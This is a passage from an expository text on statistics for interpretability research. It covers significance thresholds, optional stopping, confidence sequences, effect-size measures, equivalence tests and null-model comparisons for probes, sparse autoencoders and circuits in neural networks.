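false share = (threshold × false hypotheses) / (threshold × false hypotheses + power × true hypotheses).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies have 80% power at the 0.05 level.

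| Threshold | Real effects found | False positives | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.005, same sample size | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.005, 70% more data | 80 | 5 | 6% |

The second row shows that with a stricter threshold, researchers miss 30 more effects unless they collect more data. Machete objects that one figure cannot represent a whole field, because nobody knows what proportion of hypotheses are true and power depends on the size of each effect. But Machete's own curves show that the false share falls as the threshold falls, even after allowing for the loss of power.

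The formula also shows why a threshold of 0.005 can't replace a correction for searching. If 20 of the 20,000 features in the invented dictionary had real effects, a test with 80% power and a threshold of 0.005 would find 16 of them and also flag about 100 that had none. Benjamin and colleagues agree that research with very low prior odds needs an even stricter threshold, and cite genetics, which uses 0.00000005.

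Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, answered that 0.005 is as arbitrary as 0.05. They want researchers to choose a threshold for each study, before collecting data, by comparing the consequences of false positives and false negatives. They also want researchers to stop using the label "statistically significant". They argue that a stricter default would use up money and participants that could go to replications, and might discourage work on groups that are hard to recruit. They aren't persuaded by the genetics example, because that threshold only corrects for the number of tests and keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

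McShane, Gal and colleagues (*Abandon Statistical Significance*, 2017) would drop thresholds altogether and treat the p-value as one piece of evidence among several, alongside earlier findings, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data, and real-world costs and benefits. They point out that when a threshold applies only to new discoveries, the order of the studies affects what counts as a discovery. Suppose two studies of the same effect give p-values of 0.003 and 0.02. If the study with 0.003 comes first, it counts as a discovery and the other study as a replication. If the study with 0.02 comes first, it does not count as a discovery, although the data are the same.

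Their deeper objection is to the null hypothesis, which assumes an effect of exactly zero and no systematic error. They consider this implausible in the social and biomedical sciences. It is probably implausible for many measurements inside a neural network too, since most of a network's parts feed into most later parts. A test of exact zero then mainly shows whether the sample was large enough to detect a difference from zero.

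The case for justifying the threshold seems strongest in interpretability, because data is much harder to collect in some studies than in others. A researcher who can generate 500 new tasks overnight has little reason to rely on a p-value of 0.03. But when the unit is a training run, a two-sided sign-flip test needs at least six runs to get below 0.05 and nine to get below 0.005, and each run may be expensive. A threshold is useful for deciding which features to investigate next, and it is sensible to base it on how much work a false lead would waste. When a paper simply reports one finding, the exact p-value and an interval are more informative than whether the result passed a threshold. For example, Nadaf's p-value moved from 0.033 to 0.052 with the choice of unit, but both values are weak evidence.

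### What replication studies found

Benjamin and colleagues also used evidence from replications, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data. In psychology, 50% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the rates were 85% and 44%, but they came from only 16 studies.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, with 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, but only 28% of those with larger p-values did. Bogdan cites both figures when he urges interpretability researchers not to settle for a p-value of 0.02.

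He also argues from statistical power. If a study has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, only about 26% of its significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about two fifths should be below 0.001. If most of a paper's significant results lie just under 0.05, either the study was underpowered and lucky, or its author tried several analyses until one gave a significant result. He recommends collecting more data and aiming for 0.001, since interpretability data are usually easy to get.

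Lakens and colleagues note that when researchers adjust an analysis until it passes, they tend to get p-values just below 0.05, so the gap between 74% and 28% partly reflects how people reached those values. The gap therefore does not show that a stricter threshold would by itself make research more reliable. If every field adopted 0.005, some researchers would adjust their analyses until they passed that instead. Lakens and colleagues also point out that the psychology comparison has a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the 0.005 standard.

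Psychology has moved in the direction Bogdan recommends. He studied 240,000 papers from 2004 to 2024 and summarises the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. Fewer significant p-values now fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and the median sample in social psychology has grown from 80–100 participants to about 250.

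### Adding rollouts until the result passes

Collecting more data can mislead if the researcher decides when to stop by checking the p-value. Suppose the feature has no effect. The researcher runs 100 tasks, finds a p-value of 0.20, runs another 100, tests all 200 together, and continues this way until the p-value drops below 0.05. This is called *optional stopping*. Each test is another chance to get a false positive, and the researcher stops at the first one, even if more data would have raised the p-value again.

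If the five looks used separate data, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Successive looks share most of their data, so the real figure is lower. The test statistics at the fourth and fifth looks, for instance, have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. For equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, the standard calculation gives these results:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive at 0.05 | Threshold at each look that restores 5% |
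|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

The last row matches a calculation for medical trials that the statistician Klim McPherson published in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

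Bogdan thinks optional stopping is harmless if the threshold is strict enough, but his numbers seem too optimistic. For someone who tests after each of 100 observations, he puts the false positive rate at about 12% with a threshold of 0.05 and about 5% with a threshold of 0.01. The standard calculation gives about 37% and 11%.

His target of 0.001 is safer because, by the same reasoning as in a Bonferroni correction, up to 50 looks at that threshold keep the total false positive rate at or below 5%. But a result that reached 0.001 on the 50th look is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.001 from a single planned test. The estimated effect will also tend to be too large, because the researcher stopped when it looked impressive. The researcher can avoid both problems by treating the first batch as exploration, choosing the size of a second batch in advance, and testing the second batch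 alone.

Data should count as easy to collect only when it is easy to add independent units, which here are tasks. In the invented example, the feature pushed towards the chosen action in 52% of steps, and the shares for single tasks had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points. If 52% is the true share for such tasks, an estimate of 52% would reach p = 0.05 with about 160 tasks and p = 0.001 with about 450. With more rollouts of the original 20 tasks, the same estimate would reach neither threshold, because its standard error cannot fall below 2.5 points.

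### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Interpretability researchers tend to watch results as they arrive, so deciding in advance when to check them is awkward. A *confidence sequence* makes this unnecessary. It gives an interval after every observation, and in at least 95% of studies, all the intervals contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check as often as they like and stop for any reason.

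Asiaee builds a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity on this idea. It applies to any experiment that changes a network's internals and gives each trial a score between 0 and 1. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the average score covers, then tracks a confidence sequence for that average. To certify a claim such as "the average is at least 0.90", the researcher keeps running trials until the lower end of the interval passes 0.90.

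The simpler of the two versions divides the permitted 5% error among all possible looks. The nth look gets 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), so the first gets about 3%, the second 0.8%, and all the shares sum to 5%. After 2,000 trials, the interval extends 0.070 to each side of the average. An interval for a single look planned at 2,000 trials would extend 0.030, so allowing looks at any time more than doubles the width.

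The other version works like a series of bets. For every candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score multiplies the capital by

1 + λ × (score − m),

where λ is the stake, chosen before the score is known. If m is the true average, the expected capital stays at 1 whatever the stakes, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The interval consists of all values of m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20.

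Suppose every score is about 0.972 and the gambler bets against 0.90 with the largest stake Asiaee allows, 0.5. Each score multiplies the capital by 1.036, so the capital passes 20 after 85 scores. The simple version would need far more scores because it allows for them to be spread anywhere between 0 and 1, even when they hardly vary.

Asiaee tried this on GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. The circuits consisted of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. For each pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, Asiaee copied the circuit's activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measured

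recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Trials to certify 0.90 | Trials to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
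| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These numbers come from the betting version. The simple version took 1,875 trials to certify 0.90 for the largest circuit and could not certify 0.95 within 2,000. The 102 trials are close to the 85 in the calculation above, which assumed the maximum stake from the start. Certifying 0.95 takes longer because the average is near the limit. Three heads do almost as well as thirteen on this measure, so a claim that all thirteen matter would need other evidence.

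In another experiment, Asiaee shrank a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping up to half of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped the values of some of the remaining units between two images, in both the original and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduction with 256 units agreed with the original in 99.0% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the reduced networks reached 90%. The claim that a smaller network behaves like the original is therefore indefinite unless it specifies how strongly the test disturbs the networks.

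Asiaee tested the guarantee by simulating 500 studies, checking the interval after every 10 trials and stopping each study as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the studies, above the guaranteed 95%.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and corrects for this by giving those trials less weight. The advantage was small at best. In one test with five runs per strategy, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 trials to show that a reduced network was below 70% agreement, while sampling that learned from past failures needed 118. To certify good agreement, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 trials and the learned strategy needed 3,800.

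All of this assumes inputs are drawn independently. If rollouts are grouped by task, the scores within each task should be averaged into one, or the certificate will be issued before there is enough evidence for it. The certificate also covers only the average, so a circuit with an average recovery of 0.96 could still fail completely on a few prompts.

### A tiny effect can pass any threshold

For n independent observations, a correlation r is roughly r × √n standard errors from zero when r is small. With 10,000 observations, a correlation of 0.02 is two standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.046. It explains 0.02², or 0.04%, of the variance.

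| Independent observations | Smallest correlation below 0.05 | Below 0.005 | Below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |

With 10,000 observations, lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the smallest significant correlation only from 0.020 to 0.033. The dispute over thresholds therefore matters less for large sets of rollouts than for psychology, where small samples at least guaranteed that a significant correlation was not tiny. But in small samples, only overestimates of the correlation reach significance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) repeated studies from 164 papers. Among those for which a correlation could be calculated, the median original sample was 206, and the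 median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The correlation dropped by 58%, but the variance explained dropped by 82% because it is the square of the correlation. The same result can therefore look large or small depending on which measure of effect size a paper reports.

### Five ways to report one effect

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and the margin is the log-probability of the preferred action minus that of the other. The margin averages 4 across many tasks. Removing one feature lowers the average to 3, and removing the whole layer lowers it to 0. The table reports the effect of removing the feature for two sets of tasks. With and without the feature, the margins have a standard deviation of 2 in one set and 1 in the other, where the tasks are more alike.

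| Measure | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in margin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standardised difference (raw difference / standard deviation) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between removal and margin | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Variance explained | 6% | 20% |
| Share of the behaviour removed | 25% | 25% |

Removing the feature had exactly the same effect in both sets, but three of the five measures changed because the tasks in one set were more alike. Standardised differences and correlations are useful for comparing outcomes with different units, but they are a poor guide to the size of a mechanism's effect, since a researcher can increase them just by picking similar tasks.

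The *raw difference* avoids this problem, but readers need to know what one unit means. A fall in the margin from 4 to 3 lowers the probability of the preferred action from 98% to 95%. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5 is also one unit, but it lowers the probability from 62% to 38% and reverses the agent's preference.

The *share of behaviour removed* is often the measure closest to what interpretability researchers claim, and Asiaee's recovery score is the same idea in reverse. The share depends on what counts as complete absence of the behaviour. If the researcher replaced the layer's activations with their averages instead of removing them, and the margin then fell only to 2, the feature's share would be 1/2 instead of 1/4. Shares also don't have to add up to 100%. Two features that back each other up might each have a share near zero, although removing both would destroy the behaviour.

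The difficulty of the measurement also matters. Bogdan suggests that a moderately accurate probe that uses a single token can be more impressive than a more accurate one that uses a whole response. All five measures compare the effect with zero, which may be the wrong baseline if an untrained network shows an effect of similar size.

### Why averaging raises a correlation

Correlations also depend on whether the researcher first averages over rollouts of the same task. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tasks with more files lead to longer rollouts. The variance of rollout length, in arbitrary units, has three parts: 1 from the number of files, 3 from other differences between tasks, and 96 from chance differences between rollouts of the same task. The number of files then accounts for 1/100 of the variance, so its correlation with the length of individual rollouts is √(1/100), or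 0.10.

Averaging ten rollouts per task divides the last part by ten and leaves the others unchanged. The total variance becomes 1 + 3 + 9.6 = 13.6, and the correlation rises to √(1/13.6), or 0.27.

| Each data point is | Total variance | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 100 | 0.10 | 1% |
| The mean of 10 rollouts | 13.6 | 0.27 | 7% |
| The mean of 100 rollouts | 4.96 | 0.45 | 20% |

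Averaging more rollouts cannot raise the correlation above √(1/4), or 0.50, because it does not remove the other differences between tasks. The regression slope, in steps per file, would not change, because an extra file lengthens a rollout by the same amount in every row.

All these correlations are correct, but the first measures how well the number of files predicts the length of one rollout, while the others measure how well it predicts a task's average length. Averaging by task is still the right way to get a valid p-value, but a correlation of 0.45 between averages would badly mislead someone trying to predict the agent's next rollout. Comparing correlations from two studies also makes little sense if they averaged over different numbers of rollouts.

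### Deciding in advance how much matters

A researcher can build effect size into the test by choosing a *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest effect that would make a practical or theoretical difference. For the invented feature, suppose a share between 45% and 55% is too close to 50% to matter.

The researcher can then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out effects outside that band. It consists of two one-sided tests, with null hypotheses that the share is 45% or less and that it is 55% or more. If both tests reject at 0.05, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band, the researcher can claim that any effect is too small to matter. Nadaf used a band of ±0.4 standard deviations for this purpose. To claim that an effect is large enough to matter, the researcher needs an interval that lies entirely beyond the band. Asiaee's certificates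 work this way, with floors of 0.90 and 0.95.

| Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.5 | 51% to 53% | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 52% | 2.9 | 46% to 58% | Nothing yet |
| 56% | 1.5 | 53% to 59% | There is an effect, but it may be too small to matter |
| 59% | 1.5 | 56% to 62% | The effect is large enough to matter |

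The first two rows show the running example, with 10,000 independent steps in the first and 20 tasks in the second. Under an ordinary test, the first result would be highly significant and the second would not be significant. It would be wrong to conclude either that the feature matters in the first case or that it does nothing in the second.

Showing that an effect is negligible takes a fair amount of data. If the true share were 50%, the researcher would need nearly 60 tasks for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, and about four times as many for a band half as wide. The researcher has to fix the band before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that gives the desired answer.

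For a monitoring claim, the bound can be based on how much people can review and how many misses they can tolerate. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps, 100 of them dangerous, and reviewers can read 1,000. A feature is active in 1,000 steps, and 50 of those are dangerous. Reading those steps would catch half of the dangerous ones, while reading 1,000 random steps would catch about one. But the correlation between the feature and danger is only 0.16, which explains 2.4% of the variance, so the feature would fail a general rule against small correlations. The bound should therefore apply to the share of dangerous steps caught at a fixed amount of reading. If the dangerous steps all come from different tasks, the 95% interval for that share is about 40% to 60%, which supports a claim of "at least 40%" but not "at least half".

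For a debugging claim, the bound can come from the best alternative fix. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and rewriting the prompt would cut this to 15% with almost no effort. Removing a suspicious feature is then worthwhile only if it lowers the failure rate by more than 5 percentage points. In a trial with 200 separate tasks per condition, removing the feature lowers the failure rate from 20% to 10%. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 3 to 17 points, so removing the feature almost certainly helps, but it may not beat the prompt. If the true reduction is 10 points, the researcher would need nearly 800 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 5.

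## What should the finding be compared with?

All the calculations so far compared the invented feature's 52% with 50%, as if an irrelevant feature would push towards the chosen action exactly half the time. That is probably wrong. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions by adding up 250 unrelated contributions of similar size and taking the action that the total favours. Every contribution has a small say in the total, so each one agrees with the agent's choice slightly more often than not. If the contributions are normally distributed, the share is

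1/2 + arcsin(1/√250) / π ≈ 52%.

The feature would then matter exactly as much as each of the other 249 parts of the sum. With enough tasks, a test against 50% would correctly detect an effect, but it would detect the same effect for each of the others.

Comparing a finding about a neural network with a *null model* is more informative than testing it against "no effect at all", which is often the wrong null hypothesis. A null model is a system or procedure that shows what the analysis returns when the claimed mechanism is absent.

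### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon that seemed to respond to the task. These apparent responses were false positives, caused by testing many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

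*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a neural network. The researchers randomized all the weights of BERT, an early language model. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they checked whether the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

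The correlations are easy to dismiss, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and did not expect the correlations to survive a correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, since it held up in cross-validation. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe had found a real relation between activations and sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

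### A test against random networks

The same paper's appendix gives a test that separates what a network has learned from what was already in its input.

1. Calculate a statistic for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each random network, including the training of a new probe.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

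p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were just another random network, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with B random networks. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. That is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. According to the paper, no dead-salmon findings can remain after this test if all the weights are random. That claim is slightly too strong, because up to 5% of random networks would still pass at a threshold of 0.05.

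As with random sign patterns, this limit matters more in a search. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 layers of the standard BERT would require at least 239 random networks. If the researcher instead compared the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, 20 random networks would be enough.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test can easily miss a modest difference.

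For the second task, probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a simple baseline. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and would still be present after passing through random layers.

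The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the model's learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any further processing, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network, this small difference amounted to about 25 standard deviations, because random networks hardly differ from one another on this task.

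### Matching the null model to the claim

Each null model keeps some things fixed and randomises others, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the analysis score this well if the labels were unrelated to the activations? |
| Random directions of equal size | The network, the inputs and the strength of the intervention | Would any intervention of this strength have the same effect? |
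| Re-initialised layers | The rest of the network | Did training these layers add anything to the information that reaches them? |
| Fully random network | The architecture and the inputs | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and the number of connections | Would any circuit this large do as well? |

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the probe on the untrained BERT, because the reviews' labels are related to their words. Shuffling is useful for detecting overfitting or an uncorrected search. As with the earlier permutation tests, the researcher has to shuffle whole independent units, not single steps.

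Random directions are the natural comparison for the invented feature. Suppose the researcher scores 999 random directions of the same length on the same 20 tasks, and 310 of them push towards the chosen action in at least 52% of steps. The p-value is then 311/1,000, or about 0.31, so the feature's share is not unusual among random directions. This result covers only the 20 tasks. To make a claim about new tasks, the researcher could subtract the random directions' average share from the feature's share on each task and test the 20 differences.

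Random directions can be too weak a baseline. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random mostly misses those high-variance directions, so almost any direction learned from the data would look impressive by comparison. A fairer baseline would be random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance, or other features from the same dictionary that are active about equally often.

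### TCAV and random concepts

Been Kim and colleagues built a comparison of this kind into TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish pictures of striped things from random pictures, which gives a direction for "striped". For each zebra picture, the researcher then calculates the derivative of the zebra score in that direction, which shows whether a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive derivative. Each derivative is a local explanation, so the TCAV score is the same kind of aggregate as the invented 52%.

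Even a set of unrelated pictures gives a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a concept's direction many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. Their software instead compares the scores with those of random concepts, which are directions learned from two sets of random pictures.

The comparison with random concepts seems safer because a score far from 0.5 may not be surprising in itself. If the derivatives for different zebra pictures are similar, a random direction may raise the model's zebra output for nearly all of them or nearly none. With either comparison, the 500 directions are not independent observations, because they all use the same striped pictures and the same zebra pictures.

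### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge which of the marked words in new examples activated the feature. The labels scored about equally well for trained and random models, but much lower in a control that replaced every word with fresh random noise.

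The method scores a feature by how easy it is to describe, and a feature that responds to a single word is very easy to describe. One reply in a forum thread about these results, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that such features explain the similar scores. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many features responded to one word, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest.

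Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random models. Some features of the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate labels, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. Because a random model can also produce a high average label score, such a score is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Heap and colleagues do not conclude, however, that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

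### Autoencoders with random parts

The other way to test an autoencoder is to keep the trained language model and randomise the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three baselines of this kind. The first froze the decoder, which contains the directions that rebuild the activations, at its random starting values and trained the rest. The second did the same with the encoder, which determines which features are active. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

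These are the paper's headline comparisons:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is far from random. It lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees from its starting point, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. A direction that started out unrelated to a concept could therefore end with a similarity of 0.6 to it, whereas two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

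The stricter baselines did worse on most measures. The autoencoder explained 58% of the variance with a fixed decoder and 60% with a fixed encoder. Both baselines scored about 0.6 at editing facts, and only about 30% of the features with a fixed encoder had a label accuracy above 0.7. The exception was probing with one feature per concept, where a fixed decoder did as well as full training in one comparison (0.70) and a fixed encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These probing scores are high partly because the probe uses the best of 73,728 features, and some of them will match a concept by luck.

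A gap of 0.03 is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise in the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. From the spread, Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by 0.016 for label accuracy, or 0.035 for probes with one feature, before the difference is reliable. By this standard, full training improves the labels slightly, but the headline gap for probes could be noise. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different autoencoders and scored them somewhat differently.

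Chanin also compared autoencoders with earlier stages of their own training. Two common benchmarks measure how cleanly one can remove a concept by deleting features. With 500 features deleted, scores on both fell as training continued. This could mean that training makes autoencoders worse, but it is much more plausible that the benchmarks are faulty at that setting.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

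A trained autoencoder can clearly beat a random one on more demanding tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match corresponding items, for example in formal mathematics or between languages. The random autoencoder had the same number of features, 131,072, and the same number active at once. The researchers had decided in advance to keep their main claim only if the trained autoencoder was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They ended up with 17, and it was better in 16 and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, its lead was between 0.10 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first.

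### Testing circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed tests for circuits and applied them to six published ones. A compiler had built two of the circuits into small networks, so the right answer was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained language models. One completes the sentences about Mary and John. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit fills in variable names in code documentation.

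Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full network.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing at least 90% of connections that the researcher has added at random.

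| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |

None of the discovered circuits was close to equivalent to the full network. The Mary-and-John circuit did better than the full network on 24% of inputs, and the others did better on 3–10%. Some circuits were also larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary-and-John circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little loss. Similarly, in Asiaee's later experiment on the Mary-and-John task, three attention heads restored the behaviour almost as well as thirteen.

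Passing these strict tests is weaker evidence than it seems. In all three, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data show a fault, and passing is easier with fewer inputs. The induction circuit passed two tests on only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. A test with a band of acceptable differences, like the equivalence test described earlier for the feature's share, would instead require the data to show that the circuit is good enough.

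Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from input to output until each had the required number of connections. A published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits they drew to show that it reproduces the network's behaviour better than 90% of random circuits. Larger random circuits make the test harder. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits did significantly better even than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30%.

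Removing circuits gave less clear results. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any part of the network, this was still true for all but the docstring circuit. But for the Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits, replacing the activations of the whole network did less damage than replacing only those of the circuit. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead of copying them from altered prompts, so damage alone is not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality.

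Later work has extended this approach. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these circuit tests the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, and applies the same idea to probes by testing against random networks. Asiaee's certificates replace the pass-or-fail result with a guaranteed minimum for how well a circuit works.

### A second explanation can pass too

Beating a null model, such as an untrained network or an arbitrary circuit, rules out only that alternative. Other explanations of the trained network might pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data of the right kind would determine it uniquely, and explanations of neural networks often aren't identifiable.

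The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out, because A alone and B alone are equally small and play identical roles. It also excludes the best answer, both together, as this table shows.

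| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
| A and B | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Only the circuit with both units predicts what happens when the researcher changes one of them. More ordinary inputs would never have revealed this, however small the standard error became. Testing by intervention is harder in a large network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, as part of a wider proposal to treat interpretability as statistical inference.

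In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. They also searched for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even when the researchers intervened on the network's internal values.

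As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

For many purposes, these counts somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm. Someone who wants to know just the algorithm has fewer competing explanations to rule out, although the XOR example still had at least two. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such small networks. But they did find the problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

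Whether the competing explanations matter depends on what the researcher wants to do. In the example with A and B, a researcher can predict the output for ordinary inputs from either unit alone. But a researcher who accepted A as the explanation and removed it would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it.

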